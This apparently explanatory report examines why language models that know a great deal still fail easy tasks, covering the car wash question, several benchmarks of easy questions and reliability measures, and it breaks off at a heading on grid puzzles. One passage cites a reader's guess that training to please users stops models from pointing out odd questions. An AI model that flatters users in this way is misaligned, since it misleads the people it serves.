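# Gaps between human and AI understanding: why models that know more can still miss what a person sees

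## Knowledge, understanding and how language models work

Large language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. They are trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, and they can reproduce a good deal of it, from drug interactions to case law. Yet they sometimes fail at tasks most adults do easily, such as counting objects in a photograph. In this report, a *gap* is a task, or kind of task, on which people reliably do better than a model that has the relevant knowledge.

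Two publications, four days apart in November 2026, showed AI helping to solve a famous mathematical problem and sometimes failing elementary questions. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, was until then probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the communities that build Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 24 November, *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), presented elementary questions that leading models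 still sometimes get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best models in the exam answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, so these failures are occasional. The two results also don't come from a single model. djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that Alpöge worked with internal Claude models, while the exam covered 18 models from several companies, including Anthropic. Still, a person who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would hardly ever miscount mugs, so even occasional failures need an explanation.

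### How a language model works

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, usually words or parts of words, and replaces each one with its number on a fixed list. The model therefore does not receive the letters directly, which matters for spelling. It turns each number into a vector, a long row of values, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, so that "bank" after "river" gets a different vector from "bank" after "savings". The last layer gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

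Training sets the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that decide what the layers do. The weights start out random. At each position in the training text, the computer compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next and works out a penalty, the loss:

loss = −ln p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The computer then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over a very large body of text.

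Training a model to predict text does not obviously produce more than a good mimic. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explained why it might in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. To continue "two plus two equals", a model has to come up with four. If Mary leaves an item in a room in a story and Chuck removes it without her seeing, a model has to keep track of what Mary believes to continue the story well. On this view, a model has to solve the problems in a text to predict it well.

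Amodei also described how models gain abilities such as addition gradually, even when they seem to learn them suddenly. The probability that a model gives to the correct sum rises from one in a million to one in a thousand long before it answers correctly. By the formula above, that rise halves the loss on that token, from 13.8 to 6.9, but a test that marks only final answers would show no progress.

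Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or code that has to pass tests, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. This method suits mathematics and programming very well, but it suits tasks like making a wedding seating plan much less, because no program can mark the result.

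Recent models also write *reasoning text*, in which they work through a problem before answering. Each token of this text becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can record intermediate results, use more computation on hard questions and correct earlier mistakes.

Models process pictures in a similar way. Software usually cuts the image into a grid of small squares, and a network turns each square into a vector of the same form as a token's. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel squares gives 196 of them. The model then handles squares and words together in one sequence. It has only those vectors to work from, unless the *harness*, the software around the model, lets it crop and enlarge the picture. This may partly explain why 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded were failures of visual perception. It may also partly explain why longer reasoning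 helped far less with pictures than with text, since reasoning cannot recover details missing from the vectors.

### Three meanings of "understanding"

People who argue about whether models understand are often talking about different things. A simple case from arithmetic separates them.

Two adding machines can illustrate three senses of understanding. One stores a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The other has a circuit that adds digit by digit and carries. Both return 85 for 47 + 38, and no test within the table's range will distinguish them. Within that range, they are equal in the behavioural sense of understanding, which means answering correctly across varied cases. But the table has no entry for 147 + 38, while the circuit can still calculate the sum because its internal organisation matches the structure of addition. This is understanding in the sense of mechanism.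 Most people would say that neither machine grasps that 85 could be a number of sheep. Philosophers are mainly concerned with this third sense, grasping what the symbols are about, and better circuitry does not obviously supply it.

A system can also give wrong answers when its method is sound. If the adding circuit has a worn keypad that sometimes reads a 7 as a 1, it will return wrong sums even though its method hasn't changed. A model that miscounts mugs might be bad at counting or bad at seeing steam, and we can't tell which from the wrong number alone. Linguists and psychologists would call this the difference between *competence*, what a system is able to do, and *performance*, what it does under particular conditions.

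Behaviour is the easiest of the three to test, but a few correct answers prove little. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) distinguish plain failure from unstable success, where a small change of wording turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The table of sums is an extreme case of unstable success. Nobody chose whether a language model would contain a table or a circuit, because training produced whatever is inside it. When Patel asked what happens in a model at the moment it learns to add, Amodei said researchers did not know.

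### Moravec's paradox and the jagged frontier

Long before language models, researchers had noticed that computers could do some tasks people find hard but struggled with others people find easy. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless to people because natural selection has refined them for a billion years, while abstract thought feels hard because it is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people are still bad at it.

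The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes both the pattern and the explanation in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay of January 2026. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find these dull and leave them out. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the selection itself produces a negative correlation between human and machine difficulty. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to any collection of embarrassing failures by language models. Such a collection can show that gaps exist, but not that easy tasks are generally the ones models fail.

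Narayanan prefers to divide tasks into closed domains, which have fixed rules and quick feedback, and open ones, such as law or scientific research. Mathematics in 2026 fits this division awkwardly because researchers face an open-ended choice of what to try, but a proof checker can reliably determine whether the resulting proof is valid.

The looser idea of a "jagged frontier" has largely replaced Moravec's paradox. Kelly and colleagues trace the phrase to work by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in 2023 and by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024. It means that the boundary of what a model can do is uneven, so a model can do some very difficult tasks but not some trivial ones. Unlike the paradox, the idea does not predict which tasks will be hard, so it describes the pattern without explaining it.

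AI ability is also uneven within a single subject. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, gave an example in *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, an AI system solved the geometry problem in nineteen seconds but missed a gold medal because two of that year's problems happened to be in combinatorics, its weak subject. Models' strengths also change over time. In 2023 Amodei thought models were close to superhuman at stunts like writing a page without the letter E, but he listed proving relatively simple theorems among the things they did badly. Three years later, proving theorems is their most impressive strength.

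### The complaint that models know everything and discover nothing

In the same 2023 interview, Patel asked why models that had memorised more or less all of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery, a question people repeated for years. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and that this might point to a cure. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He guessed that the models had the facts but lacked the skill to put them together, and that they were "just on the cusp" of having it.

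The complaint held up for some time. The economist Tyler Cowen returned to it in *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), on his blog Marginal Revolution, and passed on Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer. In March 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, warned that the current line of research would produce only "yes-men on servers", as Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* (2025) reported. People can be slow to make discoveries too. Breeders had selected animals for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace saw that nature might do the same, though no breeder could have read as much text as a language model is trained on.

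The complaint no longer holds, at least as Patel put it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A month later, Patel told Sanderson that this was the kind of thing he had asked for, and that he was "totally moving the goalpost" by asking for more.

Before that result, doubters could say that the successes were few and hand-picked. In April, the mathematician Terence Tao described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and this time the number of attempts was public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts it at about 4,000, a success rate of roughly 9%. The model solved 63% of the 372 problems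 in full and special cases of another 27%, using an average of about three hours of ordinary computing on each. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. Most were general proofs, so a lucky search for an exception does not explain them.

The Riemann hypothesis was an even more important case. Tao had told Patel in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account that he steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That sounds like a connection that a person and a model found together.

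Before the proof existed, Sanderson distinguished two things a model might do. It might connect two bodies of theory that people have already built, where its breadth should help most, or it might build a new one, which he thought would be a different order of intelligence. Nobody can yet say which of these the Riemann proof does. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is so long and rough that it is impossible to tell whether it contains ideas of use elsewhere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that the large benefits of the October results would come if and when mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers. For now, people have yet to absorb some proofs that computers have checked, which is a gap in human understanding.

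Two parts of the old complaint still hold. Patel's own example was a medical cure, and proving theorems does not show that models can find one. He has also named harder tests, such as posing a fruitful new conjecture or inventing a concept that reorganises a field. The value of group theory, which grew out of Évariste Galois's nineteenth-century work on equations, took about a century to become clear. No training program can wait that long for a reward, and Patel suspects that abilities nobody can benchmark are also hard to train.

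### Three explanations and several kinds of evidence

None of this tells us why a model with such powers should stumble over mugs. Three explanations dominate the debate.

- *Grounding* is the connection between a word or internal state and the thing in the world that it is about, and on this account models lack it because they learn from records of the world without acting in it.
- A *world model* is an internal representation of how a situation is arranged and changes, and on this account models have none, or only a patchy one, and fall back on familiar patterns of text.
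- The third explanation locates the trouble in how networks represent *symbols* such as letters, digits and variables, which makes it hard for them to apply a rule exactly and every time.

Song and colleagues cite studies that attribute models' failures to the prediction objective, diffuse attention on complex tasks, or the lack of bodily experience. These explanations are sometimes given for the same failure, and all three can be true at once.

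It makes sense to sort the evidence by method because each method can support a different kind of conclusion. A viral example of a model getting a question wrong shows that the failure happened, but not how often it happens. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, measures how often a model fails on those questions. If an experimenter changes only one fact in a question, the change in the answers shows what the model was responding to. Researchers have to look inside the network to learn how it produces its answers, and they have to watch people use the model for real work to learn whether a gap matters in practice. Perhaps none of these methods can answer the philosophical question about meaning.

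The date of an assessment matters as much as its method. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* opened by saying that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier, but the proof came three months later.

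## Single questions that models get wrong

In early February 2026, a Mastodon user who goes by Kevin asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where he wanted to wash his car. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, as Jo recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. This requirement is a *hidden constraint*, an unstated fact that decides the right answer.

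The wrong answers are very similar. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version of the question and sorted the failures. In about 70% of them, the model treated the question as one about distance and pointed out that 100 metres takes a minute or two to walk. In about 20%, it argued that walking saves fuel or is better for the environment. In the remaining 10%, which are the oddest, it mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. In one of these, it advised the user to walk there and then drive the car through the wash bay.

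Jo also followed up by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked. Sonnet 4.5, which had failed all 20 trials in which it received no other instructions, then corrected itself in 19 of them. Jo admits that the follow-up largely gives away the answer, but the model clearly had the relevant knowledge.

A viral question is like a case report in medicine, which describes a single patient. One patient is enough to prove that a condition occurs, if the observation is sound. The early screenshots of the car wash question were not very reliable. In *About the AI Roundtable*, Felix Wunderlich of the AI company Opper recalls that people who tried the same question got different results, and that their saved memories and settings may have affected the answers.

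### Opper's test of 53 models

Wunderlich therefore ran the question under fixed conditions and published the results as *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model received the 50-metre question with no other instructions and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. He then asked every model ten more times. Only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model. Opper has an interest in the result, because it sells access to models and tools for supplying them with context, which the write-up recommends as a remedy. It also published every answer so that others could check them.

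The average score hardly changed when Wunderlich repeated the test. Models answered correctly in 106 of 530 runs, or 20%, compared with 21% on the single run. He writes that the results got worse, but that reflects a stricter standard, being right ten times instead of once.

Ten runs are also too few to establish that a model is reliable. A model that answers correctly 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten right (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and a model that answers correctly 10% of the time has the same chance of getting all ten wrong. Sonnet 4.5 is one of the 33 models that never gave the correct answer in ten runs, but it found the answer when Jo prodded it. Wunderlich therefore goes too far in concluding that the answer "isn't accessible" to those models.

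A model can also give the correct answer for the wrong reason. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar answered that one should drive, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, it gave much the same reasoning but answered "walk" every time.

The scores also depend on each model's settings. Wunderlich used each provider's defaults. When he posted the test on the discussion site Hacker News, in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, one reader replied that GPT-5.2 had been right ten times out of ten with thinking switched on, so that it wrote out reasoning before answering. The same model had scored zero in Opper's test. Another reader found that Claude Opus 4.6, which had a perfect score in Opper's test, recommended walking in the Claude app. It switched to driving after he turned off the app's memory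 of earlier chats and its stored biographical details about him. These are reports of a few tries by strangers, but they fit Wunderlich's suspicion about the screenshots.

### What 10,000 people answered

Many readers objected that people would fail the question as well. Opper asked Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, to give 10,000 people the same question and two choices, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich had expected far more. He writes that people still did better than 48 of the 53 models, but by his own scores they beat 46, because seven models scored above 71.5%.

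With a sample this large, chance alone would shift the figure by only about one percentage point. How the people came to answer matters much more. According to VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*, Rapidata reaches them inside apps such as Duolingo and Candy Crush, where they can do a short task instead of watching an ad. Nobody pays them, and they return to their game whether or not they are right. Rapidata tracks how trustworthy each respondent is, but a Hacker News reader objected that the test had no screening question to catch people who simply tap the first button and didn't ask for reasons.

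Random tapping by a small minority can't explain the score of 71.5%. Suppose that everyone who read the question properly chose to drive. If the careless people tapped at random, half of them would have been right by luck, so they would have to make up 57% of the sample. If they all tapped "walk", 28.5% would be enough. So a fair number of people probably did read the question, at least quickly, and chose to walk.

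That would not be very surprising, since many people who are asked where to bury the survivors of a plane crash start thinking about cemeteries. The 71.5% is best read as the score of distracted people with nothing at stake, and someone standing beside a dirty car would surely do better. The test was easier for the models in one respect, because they had to write out their reasoning, while the people only chose between two buttons.

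Wunderlich also remarks that GPT-5, with seven correct answers out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person, but the two scores measure different things. GPT-5's score comes from repeated runs of one system whose answer varies, while the human score comes from many people, most of whom might give the same answer every time.

Some readers blamed the question because it doesn't say where the car is. One commenter thought the only sensible reply was to ask what the questioner meant. This objection has some support from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners normally assume a speaker is being cooperative. A cooperative speaker wouldn't ask whether to walk or drive if only one were possible, so the question suggests that walking could work. Perhaps the car is already there, or an attendant will fetch it.

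This may explain some of the human answers, but it does little to justify the models' answers. Driving is still the better guess when a choice is required, and the reasons the models gave don't mention a car that is already at the car wash. The reasons in Opper's *10x run results* include saving fuel and avoiding the hassle of parking. A model could ask the user to clarify, but the IBM scientist Chris Hay pointed out in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* that a chatbot that did so routinely would soon become annoying.

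### Older riddles with a changed detail

The car wash question, like earlier ones, catches models out by looking familiar. *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (Sean Williams and James Huckle, 2024) includes an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In the altered version, the host offers a switch without opening a door. Each door still has a one-in-three chance, so switching makes no difference, but models tended to repeat the famous advice to switch.

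Users changed the puzzle of a farmer who has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in the same way. They simplified it so that one trip was enough, but models often still gave solutions with several trips.

In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues tested models on a question that doesn't rely on a famous riddle. They told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is a sister too. Most models of the time usually failed, often with a confident explanation, and even the best were inconsistent. When the researchers changed the numbers, success rates varied widely between equally easy versions. Testing several versions is more informative than a screenshot of one wrong answer, because it rules out the possibility that one set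 of numbers was unlucky.

Models that write long reasoning text have since become much better at such questions, as the high scores in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest. But most of the models that Opper tested still got the car wash question wrong, which appeared almost two years after the Alice question.

### How common the failure is, and what causes it

Narayanan's objection about selection applies to viral questions too. Kevin's question became famous because four chatbots failed it, and we don't know how many similar questions people tried and dropped because the models got them right. The 20% success rate in Opper's test therefore applies only to this question, and we can't infer from it how often models miss hidden constraints in ordinary use. Wunderlich reasonably asks how models that fail such a trivial question could handle real business logic, but we can't answer that from his test.

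People have proposed several causes for these failures. One Hacker News reader suggested that text about walking short distances is far more common than text about errands that need a car. Another blamed training that rewards models for pleasing users, which could discourage them from pointing out that a question is odd. An AI-generated answer in Google Search attributed the failures to the lack of a world model. All of these explanations predict that a model will choose to walk, so the failure doesn't favour any of them. Researchers have to change parts of the question separately to tell the explanations apart, as *The Model Says Walk* (2026) does with the distance.

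Hay's explanation is easier to check. He told IBM that the models that failed were typically small or had thinking switched off. GPT-5.2's reported perfect score with thinking on supports this explanation, but Opper's results fit it less well. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older, lightweight model, was right ten times out of ten, while Kimi K2 Thinking was right twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right.

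Similar-looking failures can have unrelated causes. Models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry", probably in part because they read tokens and not letters. Tokenization doesn't explain why models get the car wash question wrong.

### What newer models answer

More recent models mostly choose to drive. Opper now runs a website where anyone can ask many models a question at once, and users have asked this one repeatedly. In one undated poll, *I want to wash my car*, all seven models chose to drive, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 also chose to drive in another Opper poll with slightly different wording.

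Other polls gave less consistent results. Grok 4.3 recommended walking in one of them. GPT-5.5 chose to walk in another Opper poll and to drive in a third, where Claude Opus 4.7 at first recommended walking. In a poll of 50 models, many of them small or old, Opper recorded 37 votes for walking. A single vote per model is weak evidence of reliability, and companies have since released newer models than any of these.

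The improvement may come from exposure to the question rather than better reasoning. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, told IBM that the car wash question no longer works because it is on Reddit and "it's been learned". She said the same of a puzzle about a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. Chatbots had said it was impossible to drink from, but the owner only had to turn it over. Her explanation can apply only to models that were trained after the question spread or that can search the web. It is plausible for Claude Fable 5, which called the car wash question "a classic trick question" in its answer, though a clever person who had never seen it might say the same. This is a small example of contamination, where test questions end up in the training data. When that may have happened, a correct answer to the original question is weak evidence of reasoning.

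New questions of the same type are more informative. In July 2026, Wu, Xue and colleagues published *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, which tests 12 models on 1,145 new requests that are impossible for an everyday reason, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request also includes numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. A model passed if it noticed the problem and declined to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%.

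These rates are low partly because Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had already failed. They warn that the collection does not estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. Still, it shows that in mid-2026 new questions of this kind could still mislead some of the best models available.

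## Collections of easy questions

Unlike a single question such as the car wash question, a collection of easy questions can show which kinds models fail most often. If people take the same test, it can also show where they do better than the models.

SimpleBench (2024) consists of multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and deliberately tricky wording. None should need more than a high-school education. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 213 questions with six options each, so random guessing would score about 17%.

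On SimpleBench, nine people averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was leading the models with 76.4%, and in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable reached 81.9%. The SimpleBench team cited Fable's score as evidence that people were still ahead of every model. By late November 2026 they had crossed out that claim and the words "Still Surpasses" in the page's headline, so presumably at least one model has now passed 83.7%.

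The human score is too imprecise to show when models caught up. According to Epoch AI, the nine people answered only some of the questions. If their individual scores typically differed from the average by ten points, luck in who took part could easily have moved the human score by six or seven points either way. Claude Fable was less than two points behind that score, or about four questions out of 213. The rise from 41.7% to 81.9% in about two years is far too large for such luck to explain.

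### Twenty kinds of trap

The car wash question also inspired *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a larger collection published in March, with 100 brainteasers divided equally among 20 categories. Questions in one category have a hidden constraint, like the car wash question. For example, someone whose boat needs repairs asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore. Another category covers broken devices. In one example, someone whose internet connection has failed wonders whether to google the solution or phone the provider.

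Tang tested eight Claude and GPT models. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3% of its answers right, and the much older GPT-4o got 39.7%. Scores also varied by category. On average, the models were right 40% of the time on hidden constraints and 95% of the time on questions about growth. In a classic growth puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the solver has to say when it covered half. Many people say day 24, but the answer is day 47. Tang suggests that models do well on these puzzles because they have seen so many of them. The models therefore did better on a kind of question that often fools people than on questions with a hidden constraint, such as that a boat has to be at the repair dock.

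BrainBench has no formal human baseline, however, so the claim that its questions are trivially easy is Tang's judgement. This matters most for three questions that no model ever answered correctly. Tang attributes these failures to blind spots that the models share, but the questions could also be badly written. Human answers would help to show which explanation is right.

The results for single categories are also based on little data. Tang gives the number of runs per question as ten but counts 300 responses per model, which implies three runs of 100 questions. The percentages also fit three runs. Each model's score in a category would then rest on 15 answers. Tang reports an "overthinking paradox", in which extended thinking raises scores in some categories and lowers them in others. But the 20-point fall for Opus 4.6 in one category would be a net loss of three answers, which could easily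 be chance.

### Right once and right every time

SimpleBench scores are averages over five runs, and very different models can average 82%. One model might get the same 82% of the questions right in every run, while another might have an 82% chance of getting each question right. A user could learn which questions not to give the first model, but could not fully rely on the second for any question.

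Two measures help to separate these cases. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries, and *pass^k* is the share that it solves in all k. If every try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent of each other, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model that is right 97% of the time would almost certainly be right at least once in four tries. It would have about an 89% chance (0.97⁴) of being right all four times, and about a 61% chance (0.97¹⁶) of being right sixteen times in a row.

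| Chance of success per try | At least once in 4 | All 4 | All 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 19% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 89% | 61% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96% | 85% |
| 99.9% | over 99.99% | 99.6% | 98% |

Pass@k suits tasks where a person or a program, such as a proof checker, can recognise a correct answer among several attempts. Pass^k is more relevant when nobody will check the answer.

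### How Humanity's First Exam works

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, which includes the coffee mug question, uses pass^k as its main measure. Kelly and colleagues began with AI mistakes that people had shared on X and Reddit. They expanded these into 500 trial questions, sorted those into 23 narrow skills, and then wrote new questions so that models could not have seen them in training.

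Each new question had to test a single skill, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The five included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the selection took place in May and June 2026. This filter was fairly mild, because even if each model had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, there would be a 46% chance of at least one wrong answer among the 20. The question also had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. Kelly and colleagues call these requirements simplicity, relatability and shock value.

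This produced 321 seed questions, of which the final exam uses 136, covering 20 of the skills. Each of these has three variants, so the exam has 544 questions in families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One family uses a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

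Thirteen of the exam's families test whether a model obeys strict instructions, such as a ban on something it would normally write. Only four test common sense about the physical world, so the exam provides little evidence about how models handle questions like the car wash one.

The 18 models tested included leading ones and faster, cheaper ones. Faisal reports that each model answered every question six times, without web search or code execution. For the main score, family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly in all four tries, which means sixteen correct answers.

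OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% of single tries correct and all sixteen answers right in 92.4% of families. The top five models averaged 85.8% on the family score, and the lowest of them, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. With only 136 families, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about six or seven points, so small differences in rank don't mean much.

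Most of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects for 23%. Errors of visual perception make up 73% of the wrong answers, while pictures accompany 58% of the questions (316 of 544). Models therefore went wrong about twice as often on questions with pictures as on those without, or more if some of the other errors also involved pictures.

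Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. It is also running a public competition until 15 December, with $50,000 in prizes, for new everyday questions that current models get wrong.

### Errors that cluster

If errors were independent, a model that got 97% of single tries right would have a family score of about 61%. The top five models averaged 85.8%, so their errors must cluster in certain families.

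GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated in a small share of the families. It got 2.2% of its answers wrong, or about 0.35 in every sixteen. If those errors had fallen at random, they would have spoiled about 30% of the families, usually with a single mistake in each. They spoiled only 7.6%, so a spoiled family contained about 4.6 wrong answers out of sixteen on average (0.35 ÷ 0.076). That is close to what we would see if Astra always failed one of the four questions in a spoiled family and always passed the other three, but it would also fit failing each of the four about a quarter of the time. The family score can't distinguish between these two patterns.

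BrainBench shows the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 74.0% of the questions correctly three times in a row. With its accuracy of 80.3%, it would have done so on 52% if its errors had been independent.

Whether errors cluster matters for long tasks. Rojas warns that a model that is right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try can still fail most tasks with many steps. If it is right 97% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it would fail most tasks of 23 or more steps. If its errors cluster, it might complete many long tasks but repeatedly fail those that include a kind of step it tends to get wrong. Neither the exam's percentages nor those for Wu and colleagues' impossible requests estimate the error rate in ordinary work.

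Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail easy questions because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. The top five models scored 100% on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. This seems to point to inconsistency, though some of the remaining errors could still reflect a missing ability. If one correct answer anywhere in a family is enough, a model could score 100% without ever solving some of the questions. The measure does look easy to meet, since even the model that scored 18.6% on the stricter measure reached at least 98.5% on this one.

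### Easy for people, easy for models

People make mistakes on the exam too. Faisal reports that four people tried the seed questions, and at least three of them answered each seed in the final exam correctly. They averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average covers the same seeds, more than a third of the seeds had one wrong answer out of four.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries, better than the raters. The comparison is rough, because the models also answered the variants and the raters may not have. Still, the exam as a whole no longer shows a gap between people and the best models, if a gap means that people do reliably better. The family scores don't show one either, because there is no human score to compare them with. Measuring a human family score would take some care, since a person who sees the same question four times will probably repeat the first answer.

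There may well be a gap on particular questions. In the families where Astra made mistakes, about 29% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 9% of the raters' answers across the exam. This exaggerates the difference, because only Astra's error rate is limited to families where it did badly. A fair comparison would test, question by question, whether models correctly answer the ones that people find easiest.

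In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared how difficult people find questions with how reliably models answer them. Their test set, ReliabilityBench, covers simple arithmetic, rearranged letters, geography, science and the reformatting of information. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), the researchers recorded how difficult 189 people in the United States and Britain, aged 19 to 78, judged the questions to be and how often they answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models did not become reliable on the tasks that people find easy, so users couldn't safely trust a model with a question just because the question was simple.

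The results from 2026 support part of this. Even GPT-6.2 Astra is not perfectly consistent on elementary questions, and BrainBench suggests that larger models are not always better at them. GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o Mini, were both 39.7% accurate, although the smaller one was less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test, scored 74.3%, compared with 70.7% for the standard version of GPT-5.4.

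Newer models are much more reliable than older ones. GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o on the same brainteasers, and the best models in Google DeepMind's exam now make only two to four mistakes per hundred answers, on questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong. Because of that selection, the exam can't show whether models have become completely reliable on any class of easy question. A model might never get a two-digit sum wrong, for instance, but a sum that every model always got right would not be in the exam.

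## Games and puzzles with unstated rules

Anyone who gets the car wash question wrong already has the knowledge needed to answer it. Another kind of test requires no such knowledge and checks whether a model can work out a rule it has never seen. For years, many researchers suspected that language models, however much they knew, couldn't do this from only a little experience.

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how well it does a given task. With enough practice, a system can become good at almost any single task without being able to do anything else. A chess program may beat every human player after millions of practice games and still be unable to play draughts, which a person can learn in an afternoon. A test of intelligence in Chollet's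 sense therefore has to use tasks that are new to whoever takes it and limit how much experience they get.

Chollet released such a test with the paper. It is now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The ARC Prize Foundation, which he set up with Mike Knoop, has since added ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

### A grid puzzle

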